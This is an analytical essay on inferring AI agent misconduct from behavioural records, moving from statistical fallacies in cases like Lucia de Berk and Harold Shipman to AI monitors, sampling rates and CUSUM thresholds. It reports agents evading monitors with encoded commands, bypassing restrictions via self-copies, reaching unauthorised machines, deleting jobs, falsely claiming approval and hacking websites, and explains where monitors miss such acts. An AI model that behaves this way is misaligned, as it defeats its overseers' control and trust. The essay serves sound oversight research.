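This model may be too generous to her. It implies a two-thirds chance that, of any two nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate, and nobody had measured whether nurses differ that much. Nor had anyone checked the assumption that their rates are identical, which accounts for most of the gap between 1 in 49 and 1 in 3.8 million. Green and colleagues report that the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25.

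De Berk's rate was high partly for ordinary reasons. In one hospital that Green and colleagues describe, most deaths occurred in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty, so most full-time nurses had more deaths during their shifts than outside them. A conscientious nurse also checks her patients more often and finds emergencies sooner, so some are counted in her shift instead of the next one. De Berk had earned excellent evaluations and was taking on harder tasks, and around the same time management began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward. A company that gives its most reliable agent the hardest work should likewise expect that agent to set off more alarms.

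The appeal court wrote in 2004 that its verdict did not rely on a statistical calculation. But according to Gill and colleagues, the judges required convincing proof of only one or two murders, and treated the others as proven because so many incidents during de Berk's shifts were "very improbable". The court's reasoning still depended on improbability, but it was harder to challenge because statisticians no longer had a calculation to correct. The courts reopened the case after further medical evidence emerged, and de Berk was acquitted in 2010.

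Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been right, it would have been a mistake to treat it as the probability that she was innocent. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The probability that a dog has four legs is very different from the probability that a four-legged animal is a dog. Murderous nurses and doctors are so rare, perhaps one in millions, that Green and colleagues think coincidence could still be the more likely explanation for a cluster of deaths, even if murder would make such a cluster a million times more probable than chance would. In 1988 an American judge acquitted the nurse Jane Bolding, although she had been on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, no other nurse had been on duty for more than five in a comparable period, and an expert put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge found that the prosecution had at most placed her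 at the scene.

The English doctor Harold Shipman, who may have killed as many as 250 patients, also came under suspicion because an unusual number of them died. A first police investigation in 1998 found too little to charge him. The police later learned that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour, and that he had given healthy people lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their medical records. An innocent doctor might well have a high death rate, but falsified records are very hard to explain innocently, so each such discovery has a likelihood ratio far above 2. The police knew where to look for this evidence because of the cluster of deaths. Green and colleagues think that if a careful search like this finds nothing, that may be strong evidence that the cluster had an innocent cause.

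They also recommend temporarily withholding biasing facts from some of the people in an investigation. This is easy to do with an agent's log, because the person who labels entries as suspicious does not need to know which agent produced them or whether any money later went missing.

### Adding up separate charges

The legal scholars Alon Harel and Ariel Porat made a bolder proposal in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases* (2009). Suppose a defendant faces two unrelated charges, the evidence makes each 90% likely, and the court requires 95% to convict. Courts consider each charge separately, so the court would acquit him of both. But if the charges are independent, the probability that he is innocent of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so it is 99% likely that he committed at least one offence. Harel and Porat argue that under certain conditions a court should convict him of one unspecified offence,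 which would reduce mistaken acquittals and improve deterrence.

This calculation differs from the one about split requests. Those ten signs all bore on a single question, whether the agent was evading the limit. Harel and Porat combine the answers to two separate questions, each of which the court has already answered with 90% probability.

However, their calculation is just as sensitive to dependence between the charges. If both charges rely on the same witness, and the only doubt is a 10% chance that he is lying, then the defendant committed either both offences or neither, and the probability of at least one is still 90%. A judge who has just heard strong evidence on the first charge may also overestimate the probability of the second.

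Selection is a more serious worry, because a prosecutor who could add up charges would have a reason to collect weak ones. Twenty independent charges at 14% each make it 95% likely that the defendant committed at least one offence, although he is probably innocent of each one taken alone. People who are often accused because of where they live or what they do for work would face this risk most often. The court also couldn't tell a convicted person which act was his crime, which would make it hard to choose a fair sentence or to mount an appeal. The same arithmetic can also help defendants. If a court convicts someone of ten offences at 95% each, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the convictions is wrong, and a court that adds up probabilities for the prosecution should presumably do the same for the defence.

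These objections seem to me strong enough to rule out accepting the proposal in general for criminal trials, but several of them are weaker when the question is whether to suspend an agent. A company that is 99% sure its agent overstepped in at least one of two incidents has good reason to suspend it while someone investigates, and no jail sentence depends on which incident it was. But engineers do need to know which incident it was before they can repair the fault.

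### Inquiry, withheld trust and blame

A defender of the purchasing agent might object to judging its actions together, since the agent did only what the company's written rules allowed. If permitted actions can lead to a sanction once somebody decides that they form a pattern, the permissions meant very little, and nobody who builds or uses the agent can know in advance how to avoid one.

The objection is right about blame. To blame the agent or the people responsible for it, the company needs to identify a rule and show that someone broke it. A likelihood ratio can make a violation probable only if there was a rule to violate. Many companies forbid splitting a purchase to avoid approval. Under such a rule, the ten requests are evidence of a forbidden act, and the agent's defender can no longer call them all permitted. But at a probability of 9%, that evidence is far too weak to justify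 blame.

An inquiry requires much less, because it does not presuppose that anyone did wrong. A reviewer may ask about an order even if the agent had permission to place it. She still needs a reason, and should look no further than that reason requires, because reading the agent's instructions or telephoning a supplier takes time and may expose private correspondence. If she finds an innocent explanation, she should record it beside the flag. Otherwise a colleague who sees the same ten flagged requests six months later may count the earlier suspicion as further evidence of wrongdoing.

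Withholding trust is different because the manager takes away nothing the company had promised if he declines to raise the agent's limit to €10,000. He may decline on a 9% chance of evasion, just as a lender may turn down a loan without accusing the applicant of fraud. Suppose the higher limit would save €200 of his time a year, and an evasive agent would use it to waste €5,000. At 9%, the expected loss is €450, so he should refuse. If allowing for the possible instruction lowers the chance to 0.02%, the expected loss is €1 and he should agree.

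This freedom is more limited when withholding trust hurts somebody. A nurse whose hospital suspends her as a precaution still loses her income and probably her reputation. Suspending a software agent does it no comparable harm as far as anyone knows, but a small firm that supplies the agent may lose its main customer, and a worker who depends on it may miss a deadline. The company then owes those people something closer to what it would owe an accused employee, including a chance to explain the ten requests before it decides.

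## Systems that read whole histories, and how well they work

The reviewer who suspects the purchasing agent can read the ten split requests herself. OpenAI's internal coding agents, however, produced tens of millions of trajectories in five months. At one minute each, ten million trajectories would take one person about 80 working years to read. Companies therefore use monitors, programs that read an agent's actions and flag some of them for attention. Many monitors are language models. To judge a monitor, a company needs to know how much of the record it reads, how much misconduct it catches and how much ordinary work it flags by mistake. Published results usually leave out at least one of these.

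### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's method for catching click farms, which Sumers and colleagues named hierarchical summarization in February 2025, condenses the record in two stages. First, a language model reads one interaction, meaning everything the agent received and produced in reply. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the fragments of text or image that a model processes. The model writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on how that user uses the agent. The original interactions would be too long to read at once.

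The instructions for the report describe several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the user's activity to one of them. Anthropic's staff use the tier to decide which reports to read. Each report also cites representative interactions, and a reviewer who finds the report worrying reads these and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a model that has misjudged a user will tend to cite interactions that support its judgment. If the reviewer confirms a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

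The model is also instructed to flag plainly harmful use that the tiers don't describe. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the tiers didn't include. An ordinary classifier, trained to recognise a fixed set of harms, would have been less likely to flag them.

To test the first stage, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from colleagues deliberately misusing the system. They graded each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They rated 96% of the summaries at least "Mostly" accurate, which Anthropic considered good enough for judging harm, and 98% at least "Mostly" complete.

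Those are good scores for single summaries, but a report may draw on hundreds. In a report built from 200 summaries, about eight would fall short on accuracy. Completeness is also hard to judge, despite the 98% score, because a detail's importance can depend on an interaction that the rater isn't reading. In run B of the purchasing log, for example, the agent replaced Norvik's account number. "The agent updated a supplier's details after receiving a notice" would be a fair summary of that run. In run D, the agent paid Norvik €9,200. A model that later read the two summaries together would have no reason to connect them, because the first doesn't mention a bank account.

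The reports on whole users were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences about patterns. Anthropic validated them while using them, and its reviewers found them highly reliable. It also compared the assigned tiers with the reviewers' verdicts to measure precision (the share of flagged users who deserved the flag) and recall (the share of harmful users who were flagged), but Sumers and colleagues give no figures for either. In the procedure they describe, a reviewer opened the original interactions only if she agreed that the report pointed to a violation, so both the monitor and this check would have missed a harmful user whose report looked innocent.

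Reports that each cover one user also can't show harm spread across many users. If each of the five branches had its own account, for example, no single report would include all their monitor orders. Anthropic's separate system, Clio, groups similar interactions across many users.

Some evidence suggests that reading across interactions detects misuse in practice. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a report by Anthropic, describes attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer. Anthropic reported that it caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, but nobody knows how many it missed.

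### An outside test

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tried Anthropic's two-stage method on their CUAHarm benchmark of 104 malicious tasks. In 52 of them, the agent has to do something harmful on a working computer in a sandbox, such as turning off the firewall or adding a hidden user with full control of the machine. The agent gets up to 15 steps, and a program then checks the computer to see whether, for instance, the firewall is off. The other 52 are common malicious prompts, such as a request to write fake news. The nine language models in the study completed between 42% and 90% of the computer tasks.

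Four language models then served as monitors. Each judged after every step whether the task was malicious, and one positive judgement was enough to flag the run. In the revised version of the paper, whose figures differ from those in the first, the monitors caught an average of 77% of the computer tasks. Averaged in the same way, the results for the common malicious prompts come to about 94%. Tian and colleagues think the gap arises because a chatbot's answer is complete, whereas each step in a sequence could belong to several different plans.

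The 77% also depended on the monitor being able to read the user's instruction and the agent's written reasoning. When it saw only the commands, the average was about 65%, although this figure is not strictly comparable because it excludes runs in which the agent refused before doing anything. In one task, the agent copied a user's pictures into a folder called "upload". When the monitor saw only the commands, which looked like a backup, it passed the run. It flagged the run when it could also read the reasoning, in which the agent repeated that it was to copy the pictures "stealthily". The monitor would not have had this evidence if the agent had left its aim out of its reasoning.

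Occasionally, giving the monitor the agent's reasoning made it perform worse. In one case, an agent was told to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. It ran a program that strains the processor, then switched the machine off. The monitor that read only the commands flagged this as malicious, but the one that also read the reasoning classified it as a legitimate stress test.

Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, and it helped the newer of two monitors more. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the comparison involved one agent and 52 tasks, and a gain of that size means roughly five to seven more tasks caught. Most runs also finished within ten steps, so the experiment shows that summaries can help a monitor understand a short run but provides little evidence about a user's history over several months.

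All 104 tasks in CUAHarm are malicious, so it cannot measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every run would score 100%. Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the computer tasks, but used them to test whether one agent failed because it refused or because it lacked the skill. They report no monitoring results for the harmless versions.

### OpenAI's two monitors

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reads the trajectories of its internal coding agents after they have acted. It covered 99.9% of their traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models, and it could read everything the agent had seen, done and reasoned. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. Among other things, the monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get past monitoring,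 and agents that had called on other copies of themselves to get around a restriction.

According to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, the system had by then run for five months and read tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them staged by OpenAI's testers. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan. Assuming the system read at least 10 million trajectories, at most about one in 10,000 set off a moderate alert.

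That rate is very low compared with the rates in an outside study of real coding sessions. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions and found severe monitor evasion in about 2% and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. One agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. At 2%, ten million trajectories would contain 200,000 such cases. OpenAI and Transluce may use different thresholds, and the agents and users they studied differ too. But a gap of at least two hundred times could also mean that OpenAI's monitor misses many cases, and we can't tell from the alert counts which explanation is right.

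OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor misses little is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases. ("Offline" means that the monitor reads the record after the action.) GovAI recommends planting synthetic attacks in the traffic and publishing the share that reach a human reviewer. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag such attacks, but a later filter may discard a flagged transcript. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filter passed on 60% of those, a person would see only 54%.

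Another worry is that OpenAI uses its latest model to monitor agents built on the same model. If that model had begun to scheme, the copy monitoring it might hide the scheming. OpenAI's researchers accept that they need to watch for this, but they think using the strongest available monitor is worth the risk for now, because the misbehaviour they mostly see comes from an obsession with finishing the task. That reason is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI learned much of what it knows about its agents' conduct from these same monitors. Having older models read the same trajectories, as OpenAI also does, is a real safeguard.

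The second monitor came after OpenAI suspended its long-horizon model for working around restrictions. It reads a trajectory during the run and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or OpenAI. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue. Such a monitor could have stopped the purchasing agent before it paid an invoice, provided that all the relevant actions happened in one run.

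OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it published no catch rate. The model may not have misbehaved in every replay, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild each situation exactly. OpenAI had also used the same kind of incidents to design its new evaluations, so the test is better evidence of how the safeguards handle known failures than of how they handle new ones.

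The label "low severity" also deserves some caution. In one case the monitor missed, the model found that a resource had disappeared. Without a good reason, it then connected to its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to connect to those of other OpenAI employees. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It gives no false alarm rate, saying only that the monitor's first version was deliberately cautious and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. That rate matters more for a monitor that pauses work than for one that reviews it afterwards, because a user whose sessions stop every hour for no good reason will soon click "continue" without looking.

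### Choosing which actions to examine

Having a language model examine every action is expensive, and a cheap set of rules can pick out the ones that deserve it. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, described such a method in October 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The system logs what the agent does, what it writes as reasoning and what it exchanges with the outside world, in a store that the agent can neither read nor change.
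2. Before each action runs, a set of fixed rules decides whether it needs a closer look. Some rules concern the action alone, such as a certain type of command. Others concern a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context and then an outgoing transfer.
3. If a rule applies, a language model reads the task, the rule and the agent's most recent log entries, up to a set number. It calls the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
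4. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the agent. The system then blocks the pending action and shuts the agent down.

The software that Yang built to check actions also used sequences, but he had preset seven of them. Zhang and colleagues start with one broad rule and let the model that does the auditing also rewrite the rules, along with the audit instructions, after studying the harmful runs that the system missed and the harmless ones that it flagged. They keep a revision only if it raises the score

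*J* = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

where TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, *C* is the cost in tokens, and *C*₀ is the cost under the original rule. Halving the original cost is therefore worth as much as catching five more harmful runs in a hundred.

They tested the tuned system on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks, some with malicious requests and some in which the agent causes harm through carelessness. The test set had 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs, all on tasks they had not used for tuning.

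| What the language model audits | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules cut the cost by more than two thirds and halved the false alarms, but caught seven fewer harmful runs. Auditing less can reduce false alarms because every extra audit is another chance to mistake an innocent action for a suspicious one. On the test figures, a flag from the selective system has a likelihood ratio of about 12, compared with about 7 for the system that audits everything. A company with few misbehaving agents might well prefer the selective system, even without the savings.

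The false-alarm rate is unstable, though. On the runs Zhang and colleagues used for validation, which came from a different collection of tasks, the revised rules flagged 24.2% of harmless runs, compared with 5.9% in the final test, and the likelihood ratio was only about 3. The rule about three suspicious verdicts, which combines weak signs, explains part of the gap. It added eight correct detections and one false alarm in the final test, but two correct detections and five false alarms in validation.

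Zhang and colleagues also counted it as a detection when the auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused to read a trajectory because its safety training reacted to the harmful content. In one case the model stopped refusing when they removed the word "silently" from a request to take screenshots every few seconds. Of the revised system's 59 detections, 14 were based only on refusals. Without those, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. It might be higher, because the audit stopped at the refusal and the model might have flagged a later action.

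Treating a refusal as an alarm is reasonable in a live system, since most refusals occurred on harmful runs. A refusal is less useful to an investigator, because it comes without an explanation or a list of the entries that support the alarm.

The system that audited everything caught ten harmful runs that every other system missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action, so better rules would help. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the log identified by the element's number on the page, so no rule could tell what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the language model examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. These runs need a better auditor.

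Zhang and colleagues also built two small multi-agent systems. In one, an outsider tries to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tries to have a data store destroyed. They ran ten attacks and ten harmless runs in each. The selective system caught every attack before the harmful action and raised no false alarms, using less than a fifth of the tokens of a full audit. Most of the reduction came from harmless runs, where the rules almost never triggered an audit. Real harmless work would probably trigger audits more often, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding runs with legitimate sensitive operations.

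These rules all look for sequences within one trajectory, so, like Yang's software, they would not connect the purchasing agent's change to the bank details in one run with its payment in another.

### Reading a sample

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents covers some kinds of traffic completely and others hardly at all. These are the rates in its August 2026 Risk Report, as ai.rud.is gives them:

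| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other extended reasoning where the model uses tools | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic where the model uses tools | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

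A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories a week, which Anthropic's researchers read themselves.

If a monitor reads each item with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* harmful items is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a better-than-even chance of reading at least one harmful tool call, there must be three of them if the monitor reads 25% of calls, and 347 if it reads 0.2%. Sampling at 0.2% works well for estimating how common a habit is among agents, but it will nearly always miss something that happens once.

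Sampling is even worse at finding harm that comes from a combination of calls. If the monitor reads a random quarter of the purchasing agent's calls, it has a 1 in 16 chance of reading both the change to Norvik's account number and the later payment. If it reads 0.2% of them, the chance is 1 in 250,000. The problem is smaller within a single run, because agent software often resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, as it did for the agents that Tian and colleagues tested. A monitor that reads the input of one late call can then see everything before it. This is probably one reason why the monitor that reads both input and output receives roughly half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent software, although it examines at most a quarter of the calls.

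To catch patterns that stretch over several runs, a company would do better to sample whole agents than single calls. Reading everything that one agent in four did takes about as much work as reading a quarter of all calls, and it raises the chance of seeing both Norvik entries from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. The drawback is that the company reads nothing from the other agents until it draws a new sample.

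Anthropic samples a larger share of traffic where it expected more danger, which is sensible if the expectation is right. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk were all in traffic it sampled at 0.2%. Someone from the research organisation METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

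The system did not cover some agents. Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without a record. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents by the end of August, so the rates in the table probably understate how much it reads now.

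A company can also go back and read everything once it knows what to look for. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. If each incident took up a single run, a random 0.2% sample would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted the review, and doubts its claim that monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks Anthropic which models and periods the 141,006 runs cover, and whether it can affirm that there were no other incidents. The second question is hard to answer even after a complete review, because whatever read the runs may have missed incidents.

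### The records of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest case of reading agents' records after the fact. The investigators spent six days on site and relied on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. At ten seconds per message or file, reading the message board alone would have taken four people eight hours a day for all six days.

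In the time they had, the only apparent alternative was to read a small selection of transcripts by hand. A few dozen could have shown how individual agents behaved, but not how far the operation extended. An attack that hundreds of agents carried out together has to be read as one history. To do this, Anthropic's method of grouping interactions by user would need another stage, in which a model combines the summaries of many agents. Each added stage could lose details, such as who proposed a step first.

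The objections to relying on AI readers are serious, however. The transcripts describe a break-in, the kind of content that made the auditing model refuse in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A reader that refuses or skips the worst passages will make the agents' actions look milder than they were. An AI reader may also accept an agent's account of why it did something, as the monitor in CUAHarm accepted the "stress test" explanation. A reader from the same model family as the agents may share their blind spots or, in the worst case, protect the agents.

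Investigators can reduce these risks by having models from different developers read the same transcripts, and by reading a random sample themselves. The sample has to include transcripts that the AI found harmless. Anthropic's reviewers didn't check those, because they opened the original transcripts only when a summary was worrying.

The remaining errors matter more for some questions than for others. Suppose that 700 of 1,200 agents took part in the attack, and that the AI reader misjudges 5% of the agents in each group. It would count 665 of the participants and 25 of the others, for a total of 690, which is close to the true number. But its list of participants would leave out 35 agents that took part and include 25 that did not. The total is good enough for judging how large the attack was, but someone who wants to know what a particular agent did should read its transcript.

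## Setting a threshold on a growing record

The simplest rule for acting on a record is to suspend an agent whenever a monitor flags one of its actions. This rule gets worse as the record grows. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* innocent actions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 10% after 100 actions, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000. The company would suspend every agent that stayed in service long enough.

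Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this effect on agents that another agent pressed to reveal a secret. His detector read the model's internal activity before each reply, with a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls. It raised at least one false alarm in 59% of harmless episodes. That is lower than the roughly 69% expected if flags were independent, probably because false alarms tend to cluster in the same episodes, but stopping at any alarm would still halt most harmless work. *AgentForesight* (2026) also found frequent false alarms when general-purpose language models audited runs step by step. These models raised a false alarm on 43% to 98% of safe runs, while a small model trained for the job did so on only 2.4%.

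For short runs, the threshold is fairly easy to set. The company takes many harmless runs, notes the highest score each one reached, and chooses a level that only 5% of them exceeded. But a behavioural record has no last action, so its highest score can always rise.

### Counts and rates

Allowing each agent a fixed number of flags penalises agents that take more actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 innocent actions a month collects about ten flags, while one that takes 200 collects about one every five months. Long runs can look suspicious for the same reason. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a control system that had a rule for ending long runs. Its developers disabled the rule after finding that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

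Dividing the number of flags by the number of actions is fairer to busy agents, but it can hide a single serious act. If the purchasing agent knowingly sends €9,200 to a fraudster and performs 9,999 other actions correctly, its misconduct rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the rate at which the monitor flags innocent agents.

Likelihood ratios deal with both problems because they let the company add up evidence without counting how much work the agent does. An ordinary purchase is about equally probable from a good agent and a bad one, so its ratio is close to 1, and thousands of such purchases hardly change the total in either direction. A forged approval might have a ratio in the thousands by itself.

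### When misconduct is rare

Suppose one agent in 10,000 misbehaves, and a monitor flags 99% of the misbehaving agents and 1% of the others. In a fleet of 100,000 agents, it will flag all or nearly all of the 10 that misbehave, along with about 1,000 that don't. Only about 1% of the flagged agents will be ones that misbehave.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security in 2000. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate affects this share much less.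 If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 but catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of real alarms falls only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson also considered the person who answers the alarms. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, so he used research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false, and then ignore the real alarms too.

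Research on AI agents often hides this problem by testing detectors on data full of attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time, but when attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Between 4% and 12% of the alerts were true, depending on how many of the harmless runs were hard to tell from attacks.

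In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, only 25% of the flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when to stop rogue agents, uses a test set in which 8.1% of runs are rogue, a rate its developers call realistic. About 60% of the alerts from its best detector, a language model acting as a judge, were correct. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 8.1% if it had picked runs at random. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, about 0.2% of the judge's alerts would be correct.

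A single alarm is therefore weak evidence when misconduct is rare, but ignoring every alarm would make the monitor useless. The company can get stronger evidence by combining many observations of the same agent.

### Wald's running sum

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this for factory inspection. In the test that Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out, the inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For an agent, the two hypotheses might be that it is evading the approval limit and that it is behaving well. After each large request, the reviewer adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running sum:

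*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln *r*ₙ, starting from *S*₀ = 0

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, but it produces a sum that rises with suspicious observations and falls with reassuring ones. The reviewer chooses two error rates in advance, α for accusing a well-behaved agent and β for clearing an evasive one. These fix two boundaries:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower boundary = ln(β/(1 − α))

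The reviewer concludes that the agent is evading the limit if the sum reaches the upper boundary, and that it is behaving well if the sum reaches the lower one. While the sum is between the two, she waits for another request.

With α = 0.1% and β = 10%, the upper boundary is ln 900, or about 6.8, and the lower one is about −2.3. Suppose again that an evasive agent splits 80% of large requests and a well-behaved agent splits 40%. A split request has a ratio of 2 and adds 0.69 to the sum, so ten in a row take the sum above the upper boundary. An unsplit request has a ratio of one third and subtracts 1.10, so three in a row take the sum below the lower boundary and clear the agent. On average, the test needs about 18 requests for an evasive agent and six or seven for a well-behaved one. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

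The formula assumes the requests are independent, so a standing instruction to split them would distort this sum as it distorted the product of the ratios.

When evaders are rare, an agent that crosses the upper boundary is still probably innocent. In a fleet of 10,000 agents with one evader, about ten innocent agents will cross at some point, and the evader has a 90% chance of crossing, so an agent that crosses has only about an 8% chance of being the evader. The 0.1% is the chance that an innocent agent will cross, and reading it as the chance that an agent that has crossed is innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy.

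The reviewer can include the base rate by starting the sum at the natural logarithm of the prior odds of guilt, which is −9.2 if one agent in 10,000 is guilty. The sum is then the logarithm of the current odds, and it rises above zero when guilt becomes more likely than innocence.

### Detecting a change in conduct

Wald's test ends with a verdict, but an agent keeps working after the reviewer clears it, and its model may later change or someone may hijack it. If the reviewer restarts the test after every favourable verdict, each test has up to a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and over 1,000 tests the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 63%.

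Letting the sum keep falling below the lower boundary causes a different problem: an agent's past good behavior delays the detection of later misconduct. A well-behaved agent's sum falls by an average of 0.38 per request, so after 100 requests it is about −38. If the agent then starts to evade the limit, the sum will take about 130 more requests to reach 6.8.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum, which he published in 1954 and which engineers call CUSUM, removes this credit by never letting the total fall below zero:

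*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln *r*ₙ)

The same agent now crosses the boundary about 20 requests after it changes. According to the lecture slides *CUSUM charts for detecting persistent shifts*, a chart that uses only the latest observation can catch a large, abrupt change, but it leaves out the recent history that would reveal a small, lasting one.

Since the sum can always start climbing again, every innocent agent will eventually set off an alarm, so the useful measure is the average number of requests between false alarms. This average is never less than *e* raised to the boundary, so a boundary of 6.8 gives at least about 900 requests. That is a long time for one agent, but a fleet of 10,000, each handling one large request a day, could still produce as many as 11 false alarms a day.

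After the case of Harold Shipman, researchers tried cumulative sums on the past death rates of 1,009 family doctors. Twelve doctors crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Guthrie and Love then modelled how well such monitoring would work. Over three years, it had a better than even chance of catching a doctor only if he caused ten extra deaths a year, and it raised false alarms for more than 15% of doctors. They concluded that it could at best serve as a backstop for finding a very prolific killer.

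Cumulative sums also work on an agent's log. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested them on 2,823 agent runs, looking for failures such as loops and forgotten goals. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each next step. It then measures how surprising the actual step was, subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary variation and adds the rest to a running total. In one comparison, it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

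Accumulation helped most when a failure had time to develop. The monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a monitor with no memory when at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. On another team's data, where 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting, the monitor caught only 5%. A cumulative sum is therefore a poor defence against an agent that does all its damage in one or two commands.

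Setting the baseline is harder. A monitor that Dubey calibrated on one language model did no better than chance on another and raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. It worked well again after he recalibrated it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that the classic methods assume a known or simple pattern of normal behaviour, which is rarely available for generative AI. Even a careful record of the agent's early behaviour may not provide one. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' performance in long dialogues began to decline at the first turn, before anyone could have measured what was normal. In a separate test without that early decline, a cumulative sum developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third.

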